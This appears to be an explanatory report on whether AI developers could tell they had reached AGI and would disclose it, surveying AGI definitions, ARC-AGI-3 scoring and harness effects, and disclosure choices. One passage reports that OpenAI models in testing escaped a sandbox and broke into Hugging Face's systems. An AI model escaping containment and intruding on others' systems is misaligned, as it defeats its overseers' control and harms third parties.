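# Would an AI developer know it had reached AGI, and would it say so?

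## What recognising and disclosing AGI would involve

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as people across most cognitive work, including reasoning, planning and learning from experience. People disagree about whether such a system exists yet. A few companies are trying to build one, and some of their executives think they already have. People outside those companies are left to ask whether a developer could tell that it had reached AGI, and whether it would then say so.

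The term AGI is older than the companies' interest in it. Pei Wang, a computer scientist who helped organise the first AGI conference in 2008, told O'Brien (2024), in *Big Tech wants to build artificial general intelligence*, that mainstream research had turned away from its early aim of building a thinking machine. The "G" was a signal to people who still wanted to try. In the same article, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, called AGI "a serious, though ill-defined, concept". He uses the term for AI that at least matches people at nearly everything they do with their minds, and keeps "superintelligence" for AI that is better than people. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, points out that a system's breadth is separate from its level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman at one narrow thing, while the first large language models (programs that learn from text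 to produce more text) were barely articulate but could attempt almost anything. There are also several stricter definitions of AGI, and a system can meet one but not another.

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The main ones in the United States are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (whose DeepMind laboratory makes Gemini), Meta and xAI. All five signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a non-binding safety agreement, on 29 September 2026, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. The sixth signatory, Nvidia, mainly supplies the chips. Several of these firms pursue AGI openly. In 2024, O'Brien described it as OpenAI's driving mission, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over Google DeepMind in August 2026, still calls it the laboratory's guiding ambition,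 according to Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*.

### From training to release

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes a huge amount of text and learns to predict the next token, which is roughly a word or part of one. Developers track its progress with a measure called perplexity, which falls as the predictions improve. Reinforcement learning usually comes next: the model attempts tasks by trial and error and receives a reward when it passes a test. Staff then examine what the model can do, including what harm it could cause. They may also start to use it in their own work, which is called internal deployment. Finally, the developer may release it to customers.

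GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, went through most of these steps in public view. OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 specialised chips at a site in Texas, its largest training run yet, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Before the launch, the company concluded that the model's hacking ability could reach "critical", a capability threshold in its safety framework, and slowed the release to add tests. A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer or a law requires some action. A limited set of organisations got access on 3 September, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside software developers were due to follow within days. OpenAI kept the strongest cybersecurity functions for a small group of trusted testers, so a launch does not necessarily give the public everything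 the developer has.

Some models are never released. OpenAI abandoned the planned rollout of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Unreleased models can still affect the outside world. In July 2026, Fried recounts, OpenAI models still in testing escaped from a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others.

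A developer may therefore hold something more capable than its customers have seen. The internal–external gap is the difference, in capability or in time, between a developer's best internal model and its best public one. Some gap is unavoidable, because testing takes time. The gap in late 2026 may be wide. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They described unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than the public ones, and said staff were arguing over whether to reserve future frontier models for internal deployment. These accounts are anonymous and come without published measurements, so the size of the gap remains unknown. Mills also reported that the internal models had not yet far surpassed human intellect in virtually every field.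 That is a higher bar than AGI in the broad sense, so the report leaves open whether any of them is AGI in that sense.

AI companies have another reason to deploy their systems internally, because those systems can do the research that produces more capable ones. This is called recursive self-improvement. Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that models increasingly help to develop their successors, and that Google would keep people in charge of the process. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. A developer in that position could put its best model to valuable use without selling it. It could reach AGI months before a launch, or never launch the system at all, and the questions of whether it knew and would say so would remain.

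### How a developer examines a model

Most public evidence about capability comes from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules that testers use to compare AI systems. ARC-AGI-3, a prominent benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, measures how efficiently a system learns new skills in unfamiliar, abstract, game-like environments.

A test score depends on both the model and its harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions during the test. Live Science reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness adapted to its provider and 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral one. Someone could therefore honestly say either that the model had mastered the test or that it had not.

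Recognising AGI depends a good deal on elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance through better instructions, better tools or more computing time. A developer that puts little work into it may get a low score because of clumsy testing, and so underestimate its own system. A developer can also overestimate its system. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford University, criticised "benchmaxxing", the industry's term for running a test repeatedly with small changes to find the highest possible score. That score shows what the model can do under ideal conditions, and may be a poor guide to what customers will get in ordinary use.

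### What a company could disclose, and to whom

"Telling people about AGI" covers at least four acts, and they differ in how much an outsider can check afterwards.

- A company can make the claim, "this is AGI". On its own the claim gives outsiders nothing to examine.
- It can publish measured capabilities, such as benchmark scores, the results of internal trials or a piece of finished work. Outsiders can weigh these, though often they have to trust the company about how it got them.
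- It can explain the method by which it built the system. That would help researchers to judge the result, and would help rivals to copy it.
- It can give access to the model. Outsiders can then run their own tests, within whatever limits the developer sets.

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a mathematical result produced by an unreleased research version of Claude. A staff member had asked the model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function closely connected to the prime numbers. The model failed, but it improved a known result on a related problem. It raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Anthropic published the paper, a shorter note for experts and a version of the proof that a computer can check. Two Anthropic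 mathematicians had validated the work, and two outside specialists had looked at it. Because Anthropic did not release the model, outsiders with the right training could verify this result but could not find out what else the model could do.

OpenAI made a different partial disclosure in November. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, announced that the company had decided to be more transparent about its pretraining progress, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Perplexity': Open AI's Chief Scientist Suggests Metric To Identify AI Development Limits*. This makes measurements public, while the models behind them can stay private.

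The audience for a disclosure matters as much as its content. Investors are a narrower audience than the public and have a particular interest in news of a large advance, because it bears on what a company is worth. It can be hard to inform one audience without informing the other. In November 2026, in the same week as Anthropic's flotation on the Nasdaq, one of its mathematicians, Levent Alpöge, announced what he believed was a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude's help, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic mathematician claims to have solved 167-year-old math problem with Claude*. New shareholders could read the news as well as number theorists. Alpöge did not specify in the announcement which version of Claude he had used. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* noted that the company had issued no statement of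 its own when the first reports appeared. Mathematicians had not yet verified the proof at that point.

Confidential disclosure goes only to a government, an auditor or an evaluator bound to secrecy. It suits information that a company would want to keep from criminals and rivals, such as a training method or a model's ability to break into computers. But the public must rely on the recipient to understand the information and act on it, and the recipient may depend on the developer for everything it knows. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, complained to O'Brien in 2024 that "governments only know what these companies decide to tell them".

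A developer can disclose different things to different audiences. It might let an evaluator test the model in confidence, publish a few scores, and tell no one about the method. Whether it would say so therefore depends on what is being disclosed and to whom.

### Why recognition comes first

A company can conceal AGI only if it knows it has built it. If its best internal model matched people across most cognitive work, but nobody there had tried it on enough kinds of work to notice, the company would be silent out of ignorance. A disclosure rule that depends on knowing about AGI would not catch this. Without a test they accept, outsiders would also have no way to verify a company's announcement that it had reached AGI. A usable test would have to specify which abilities count, how to measure them, what level is enough and who judges the result.

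OpenAI's handling of Astra shows the difference a written threshold makes. The company had defined "critical" cyber capability in advance as, roughly, the ability to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. People can dispute that wording or the tests, but the company had a standard to compare the model against, and a positive finding had consequences for the release. It offered no equivalent for AGI. At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. A few days earlier, Mark Chen, who leads research at the company, had put progress towards AGI at about 80%. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) pointed out that this figure was an internal estimate and that no universal scale exists for checking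 it.

According to O'Brien, OpenAI's account of its own governance in 2024 gave its board of directors the job of determining when the company had attained AGI, but the directors would still have needed some way to find out. A shared measurement would not be enough by itself either. Pachocki has proposed perplexity, among other measurements, as a basis for common limits on development, because people can track it across companies. But he did not say where the first limit should lie, and perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, which does not translate directly into what work it can do.

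A developer can still hide something without an agreed test for AGI. Its staff may have a private criterion, or a strong suspicion that they prefer not to test, and keeping quiet then is more than innocent ignorance. A company can also withhold scores, incidents and whole models that it knows a great deal about, whatever anyone calls them. The lack of an agreed test is therefore a much better defence against the charge of hiding AGI than against the charge of hiding what its systems can do.

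### Where matters stand in December 2026

Some executives say that AGI has arrived, including Brockman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has declared it twice in 2026, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Executives, sometimes the same ones, have also dismissed the term. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*; a year later he predicted that OpenAI would have a system he considered AGI before the end of 2026. When a reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler (2026), *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Researchers also disagree. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI came years ago with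 the first capable language models, while Joscha Bach, who helped to establish the field of AGI research, thinks that a truly intelligent system would not need to consume the entire internet to learn. There is no accepted procedure for settling the question, and the ARC Prize Foundation says that even a perfect score on its ARC-AGI benchmark would not prove that a system is AGI.

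## Which definitions of AGI could serve as a test

Most definitions of AGI amount to a single phrase, such as "at least as good as people at most mental tasks". Somebody who had to examine a particular model would need to know much more. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that phrases of this kind leave open which humans, which tasks and what conditions the speaker has in mind, and that the answers largely settle the verdict. A definition can serve as a test only if it comes with the following:

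- A stated set of tasks. Without one, two examiners may test different abilities and both claim to have tested for AGI.
- A human comparison group. An average adult, a trained professional and the best specialist alive set very different standards.
- A pass mark. It has to cover how well the system must do at each task, and how many of the tasks it must do that well.
- Test conditions, such as the tools, time and instructions that the system gets.
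- A judge, with enough access to run or check the test and some independence from the developer, which may profit from one answer or the other.

### Definitions based on work

OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) summed this up as a wish to make machines "smarter than people".

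To use the definition as a test, someone would have to decide what almost every word in it means. "Most" could mean most kinds of task, most hours worked or most wages paid. "Humans" could mean the typical worker in each job or the best one. The Charter doesn't list tasks, set test conditions or name a judge, although OpenAI later gave its board the job of deciding whether AGI had been reached. It is also unclear whether physical work counts. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine definitions of AGI for Google DeepMind before proposing their own. They took OpenAI's closure of its robotics division in 2021 as a sign that the company did not mean to include physical work.

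Morris and colleagues liked the Charter's focus on what a system can do rather than how it works internally, and thought that economic value might offer a way to measure this. But they objected that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no clear price, and that economic value usually appears only after somebody deploys the system. A model that could do a job might go unused for legal or social reasons. This second objection matters a great deal for a model that a developer keeps to itself, because a definition that requires value in the economy would not count an unreleased model as AGI, however capable it was. Morris and colleagues therefore proposed that a demonstration of ability should be enough, whether or not anyone deploys the system.

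A developer has similar latitude in interpreting the word "autonomous". Suppose a company requires an employee to approve each step its model takes. The model is then not highly autonomous in use, and the company could truthfully say that the model does not meet the Charter's definition, even if it would work perfectly well alone. Morris and colleagues avoided this problem by putting autonomy on a separate six-level scale, from a human doing everything to an AI agent acting without supervision. They treated the level of autonomy as a choice that designers and users make, within the limits of what the model can do.

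OpenAI's Charter also promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, the company will stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". To keep that promise, OpenAI would have to estimate how close a rival was to AGI, but the Charter does not specify the point at which a system becomes AGI. The company has since used other wordings. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which leaves out the Charter's references to work and autonomy. Its contract with Microsoft used another definition, based on profits. In April 2026 Altman published new principles that put less weight on AGI than the Charter had, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

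Other work-based definitions count occupations. Nils Nilsson, an AI pioneer, proposed an "employment test", which jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)* includes in its history of the term. It would measure progress by the fraction of the jobs people ordinarily do that machines could do acceptably. This is easier to turn into a test than the Charter's definition, because occupations are easier to list than everything that has economic value. But somebody would still have to decide what fraction amounts to AGI.

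Whether a definition refers to tasks or jobs makes a surprisingly large difference to forecasts. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys in which the median forecast for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047, while the estimated chance of full automation of labour did not reach 50% until 2116. These forecasts may well be out of date.

### Levels of performance

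Morris and colleagues' own scheme, "Levels of AGI", grades a system's performance separately from its generality, the range of tasks on which it performs that well. At the lowest level of AI performance, "Emerging", a system does about as well as an unskilled person or slightly better. "Competent" requires at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Exceptional" (originally "Virtuoso") the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. To earn a level as a general system, a model must reach it on most cognitive tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.

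At every level above Emerging, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of written English would compare the model with people who are literate and fluent in English. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd gives a practical reason for this comparison: employers fill most jobs with people who specialise in them rather than people picked at random.

The scheme also shows roughly how far apart other definitions are. Morris and colleagues thought Competent AGI came closest to most earlier ideas of AGI, and they placed the definition in OpenAI's Charter two levels higher, at Exceptional. They rated the chatbots of 2023 as Emerging. Todd notes that their 2025 update still did not count Competent AGI as achieved. That assessment covered only public systems, not any that developers might have in-house.

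Morris and colleagues did not say which tasks their scheme should include, whether any should be compulsory, or what share a system must pass. They expected the share to be very high but below 100%, because individual people also fail at some things and are still generally intelligent. They wanted a "living" benchmark to which testers would keep adding tasks. They deliberately left the choice of tasks open because they thought people from many organisations and disciplines should have a say.

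Under this approach, it is much easier to show that a system is not AGI than that it is. A tester can rule it out by finding tasks that people can typically do and it cannot. To establish that it is AGI, the tester needs it to succeed across a large and changing collection of tasks. A developer that preferred to deny having AGI could probably keep finding a few such failures for a long time. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, proposed several levels of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they had criticised Morris and colleagues for treating a system as either narrow or general.

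In March 2026, Google DeepMind published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which covers test conditions in much more detail than the company's earlier work on the problem. It divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. Examiners would test the system on many tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a large sample of people, and plot where the system falls in the human range. The tasks should be private, so that a developer cannot train on them, and an independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results. People and machines should get the same instructions and tools.

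Burnell and colleagues wanted to compare models with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education (a high-school degree in the United States), a different group from the one in the 2023 scheme. The choice of group may matter little for a general task, such as ignoring a distraction, but it could matter a lot for a specialised one. The median person in such a sample probably cannot write a computer program, so a model could beat that person at programming and still be worse than most programmers.

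Burnell and colleagues did not set a pass mark for AGI either. They argued that a system that falls behind people in even one faculty does not match the generality of human intelligence. But they wanted further scrutiny even of a system that reached the 99th percentile in all ten faculties, because no practical sample captures everything people can do. Much of the test also remained to be built. They found large gaps in existing benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and were working with academic researchers to fill them.

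Tools complicate any test of this kind. Burnell and colleagues favoured testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, because customers use the whole system and outsiders often cannot separate the parts. But if a model can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its ability to search. They had no general solution and thought examiners would have to decide how to handle tools test by test.

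### A score from human intelligence tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a complete test. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the industry's claims. The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "a well-educated adult" in the range of its mental abilities and in its skill at each. It takes ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and an AI must score all 100 to pass.

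| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models scored zero for memory storage because they could not retain new information in tasks that most people find easy. An examiner might ask the model to summarise the end of a story it read yesterday, or to repeat an address from earlier in the day. Memory retrieval covers access to what a model already knows. Here, both models got 4 of the 6 points for producing ideas and words fluently, and none of the 4 points for avoiding made-up facts.

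These 2025 scores don't cover *GPT-6 Astra* or the other models of 2026. Hendrycks and colleagues judged in October 2025 that a score of 100 was unlikely within a year. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still took its machine scores from the 2025 table. It also points out that Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out six physical or sensory abilities, including smell, touch and movement, because they wanted to measure the mind rather than the body.

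This definition has a clear pass mark, but it is higher than the wording suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100 means mastery in every domain, which is more than a college degree implies. Their sample questions include the shape of the sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council, a calculus problem, and exercises in rhythm and musical pitch. Many well-educated adults would miss at least one of these, so a system could closely resemble one and still not qualify.

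The main weakness of Hendrycks and colleagues' definition is that it relies on the grader's judgment. It specifies tasks and gives examples but does not fix a set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time, and others can decide whether the grading is reasonable. This keeps the definition from going out of date and makes it harder for a developer to train its model on the exact questions. But two graders can arrive at different totals, and a developer can grade itself. This may be good enough for a public debate, but a law or contract would have to name a grader.

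Critics have mostly objected to how the total score is calculated. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average lets great strength in one ability hide the complete absence of another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% on speed and nothing on memory storage. It would earn 9 points for speed, though it may be odd to call a system generally intelligent when it cannot retain anything new. Hendrycks and colleagues accept the point. They say a system with 90 points and no memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores along with the total.

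At a pass mark of 100, though, averaging cannot hide a low score, because a system needs full marks on all ten scores. The objection matters when somebody sets a lower pass mark or reads a total of 57 as "57% of the way to AGI". The total also depends heavily on the formula. A geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, would give GPT-5 a zero because one of its scores is zero.

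A more basic doubt is whether tests designed for humans work on machines. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, warned that a machine that matches a person's score on an exam such as the bar may not be able to do what that person could do. A person who passes a law exam can usually do many things the exam did not cover, but a model trained on similar questions may not be able to. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this problem by testing many separate abilities, and they recommend rephrasing questions to catch memorised answers. They also regard internet search as a workaround that can hide a poor memory. Burnell and colleagues would normally score the system with its search tool included, so the two groups might rate the same product differently.

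### Learning ability and lists of hard tasks

In a definition quoted by jasmi.news, François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, describes intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He thinks tests of skills a system already has measure the wrong thing. His definition accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from familiar ones. If two systems play a game equally well, but one needed ten attempts to learn it and the other a million, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

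The ARC-AGI benchmarks put part of this idea into practice. They use clearly specified tasks that people find easy, and they have an outside judge, the ARC Prize Foundation. Aguilera Briones reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private problems. GPT-6 Astra has since done far better on the newer ARC-AGI-3, but that benchmark has no pass mark for AGI. Its environments are self-contained and predictable and have fixed goals, as the technology news site Diario TI points out, whereas real situations are often open-ended.

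Chollet's definition would also be harder for outsiders to apply than for the developer. To work out how efficiently a model learned something, an examiner must know what it had already seen in training. The developer has those records and may not share them. Testing the model on new puzzles reduces the problem, but it may have practised on thousands of similar ones.

Marcus prefers a list of difficult tasks. In 2022 he proposed five: understanding a film, understanding a novel, working as a cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and translating mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. Morris and colleagues, who describe the list, thought that failing some of these tasks might show that a system is not AGI, but doubted that passing all five would show that it is. The cooking task also requires a robot body, which most other definitions do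 not.

Marcus later drew up ten criteria with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. When Jensen Huang of Nvidia declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, Marcus replied, according to Diario TI, that Astra might meet one or two of the ten. He accused Huang of offering "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester, a consulting firm, defended the claim of arrival in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, though it thought Huang's version sounded more like marketing than measurement. It objected that several of the ten criteria describe something closer to superintelligence, and that Marcus had already helped to write a different definition with Hendrycks. A list of feats makes it fairly easy to see whether a system has passed, but the list is much harder to justify, because a system might do everything ordinary people can and still fail a task that only a few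 experts could manage.

### One system, several verdicts

As an invented example, suppose a developer has a model that is excellent at mathematics and programming and at least as good as a skilled adult at most other desk work. It can work alone for a full day, but it forgets everything when the session ends. In the scoring system of Hendrycks and colleagues, it gets 10 points in each of nine domains and none for memory storage. It reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on 184 of 200 cognitive tasks, or 92%. The other 16 all depend on remembering earlier sessions.

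| Definition | Is the invented system AGI? | What decides the answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Unclear | Yes, if "work" means tasks that fit into a day; perhaps not, if it means jobs in which people build on months of experience |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Unclear | Yes, if the pass mark is 90% of tasks; no, if it is 95% |
| Ten faculties (Burnell and colleagues) | Probably not | Its memory score, if that falls below the human range it must match |
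| Ten domains (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No | It has 90 points and needs 100 |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | Unknown | How much data and practice it needed, which the profile does not include |

The model's skill at programming counts for little under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, because none of their ten domains is programming. It could count for a great deal under the Charter, since companies pay well for software. The result under the ten faculties is less certain, because Burnell and colleagues include knowledge of facts under memory, and a model that knows an enormous number of facts might get a respectable memory score overall. Morris and colleagues left open whether some tasks should be compulsory. If one compulsory task were to learn a new skill and retain it until the next day, this model would fail whatever the pass mark.

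The developer in this example could announce AGI or deny it without saying anything false. It could cite the 92% in a speech to investors and the 90 points in a letter to a regulator. People could not hold it to either answer unless it had committed to a definition and a pass mark before seeing the results.

Aguilera Briones did a similar exercise with real definitions, checking the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. Only the definition based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on capability levels, human intelligence tests and learning efficiency did not, and the claim could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence that machines were replacing workers. He chose and scored the definitions by himself, and his evidence dates from 2024 and 2025,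 so the results may not hold for newer models. He also proposed that anyone assessing a definition ask who wrote it, who profits from it, who certifies the result and who may change it. He thinks a definition is less suitable as a public standard if the company that wrote it has a stake in the result, though that does not make the definition wrong.

### Whether there is a moment to detect

Some people doubt that better tests would help, because they think AGI will not arrive on a particular day. A writer at jasmi.news contrasts it with nuclear weapons, which a country either has or does not have. She expects AI to improve unevenly, with some abilities far ahead of others. In her scenario, a company announces AGI, people argue about whether it counts, more fiercely if the model is internal, and the world looks much the same as it did the day before. Altman said in 2024 that he no longer thought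 of AGI as a moment in time and expected people to disagree even about the year. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist in people or machines. Different abilities can work against each other. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but plan badly.

Supporters of a test can accept most of this. Alcohol affects drivers gradually, but legislators still set a limit the police can enforce. Morris and colleagues already treat AGI as a path with several levels, and they want each level to have its own measurements and list of risks. A developer could know its model had passed such a level even if nothing dramatic happened that day. The limit would be a convention, and its usefulness would depend on whether people had agreed on it beforehand.

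Agreeing on a definition may be the harder part. Aguilera Briones argues that more evidence about what systems can do will not settle the meaning of AGI, because people who call something intelligent are also expressing what they value. The computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that a regulation to fit every definition of AGI would be "simply impossible". A legislator would have to choose one definition, or leave AGI out of the law and name particular abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues list several abilities that could matter strategically and could arrive before or after AGI, including engineering a virus that could cause a pandemic and carrying out AI research from start to finish without human help. Doubts about whether there is a single moment when AGI is reached are therefore a good reason not to make a disclosure duty depend on the word "AGI", but a much weaker objection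 to a duty that depends on a stated ability.

### Whether current systems already qualify

Other people think AGI has already been reached. Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued this in a 2023 essay. They considered generality the essential property, and the best language models of the time could discuss almost any subject, work in many languages, handle images as well as text, and learn a new task from a few examples.

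Agüera y Arcas told Musser that a program that predicts the next word might be general, because predicting words well requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. He suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it can gain a much wider range of abilities. In humans, other abilities are more separate from language, since people who lose language through brain damage can often still do mathematics or play chess. Language models, he says, don't cleanly separate language from reasoning, and they can use other programs for tasks they do poorly.

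Morris and colleagues replied that generality requires a certain level of performance. A model that can attempt mathematics or programming but often gets it wrong is not yet general enough. This reply was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 at 4 out of 10 in mathematics and GPT-5 at 10. Memory is the clearest remaining obstacle in their results, but a critic who relies on it would need to test the newest models before ruling them out as AGI.

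Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, also resists the claim. He told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first complaint is a weak argument against AGI, because most of the definitions require a system to match people, and most people could not do Goertzel's work as well as he does, let alone faster. The complaint about creativity is more serious but hard to test. Burnell and colleagues did not make creativity a separate faculty, because judgements of quality are so subjective, and proposed to measure related abilities such as flexible thinking instead.

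The claim that AGI is already here is therefore sound if "AGI" means the lowest of DeepMind's levels, where Morris and colleagues placed the chatbots of 2023. At the Competent level, the claim may be true of some models in late 2026, but nobody can establish that from a definition that has no set of tasks or pass mark. More test results may not end the argument either. Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4 in 2023, and according to Aguilera Briones, their critics largely agreed about what the model had done and disputed only whether it counted as general intelligence.

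## What tests and trials of real work show

A developer that wanted to convince the public it had reached AGI would probably start with test scores. The best-known scores come from benchmarks made of short, self-contained tasks that software can grade. Some testers instead give models jobs that people have done for pay, and have people judge the results. In late 2026 the best models score close to 100% on several difficult benchmarks, but on most of the real jobs outsiders have given them, they still produce work that a client or employer would send back.

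### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark most often cited in the argument about GPT-6 Astra, is a collection of 135 small puzzle games, described in the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or how to win, so the player has to work them out by trying things. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine the rules learned so far. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols to test how well a system learns rather than how much it already knows.

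The foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It keeps 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for its own competition. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation included a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person would solve them all.

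A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. Its score for a level is (*h* ÷ *a*)², where *h* is the number of actions in the human baseline and *a* is the number the model used. A model that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and the last level of a five-level game makes up a third of the game's score. A model can earn a little extra on a level by beating the baseline, but it can't score more than 100% on a game.

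Squaring the ratio lowers the score of a system that wins by trying everything. It can also change which of two models scores higher. Suppose one model finishes all five levels of a game but takes twice as many actions as the baseline on each, so it scores 25%. Another model matches the baseline on the first three levels, then gets stuck, and scores 40%. If the foundation had counted only completed levels, the first model would have won by five levels to three.

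A model's score depends on the human baseline as much as on the formula. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the baseline was the second-best of the ten people who tried each game, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By April the foundation had switched to roughly the median person among those who finished the level. The score for the same model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, doubled from 0.25% in March to 0.50% in the April revision.

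Even the April baseline leaves out everybody who failed to finish a level. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI was defending its models' results at the time, so it had an interest in a low figure. Still, a score of 50% on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't mean that a model is half as good as an ordinary person.

### Two scores for one model

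In the April revision, no leading model scored above 0.5%. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship before Astra, had scored 7.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%. OpenAI thought Sol's result was suspiciously low for a model that could finish a Pokémon game, so it looked for a cause in the harness.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported two problems with the official harness. It discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the thinking behind them. It also dropped the oldest part of the record once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed both settings to match its own products, so that the model kept its reasoning and the software summarised old material instead of deleting it (compaction). Sol then scored 38.3% on the public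 games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text.

The ARC Prize Foundation had good reason to be wary of special harnesses. Before the launch, it had invited researchers to build them around a few games and then tried them on others. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1% in one game, but in another the model scored zero with or without it. The researchers had supplied a strategy that suited some games but not others.

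Unlike a harness built for the benchmark, OpenAI's two settings contain nothing about the games. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, ruled out such harnesses but allowed general settings that any customer could use. He acknowledged that this might make comparisons between companies less even but thought that was acceptable if testers reported the settings and the cost.

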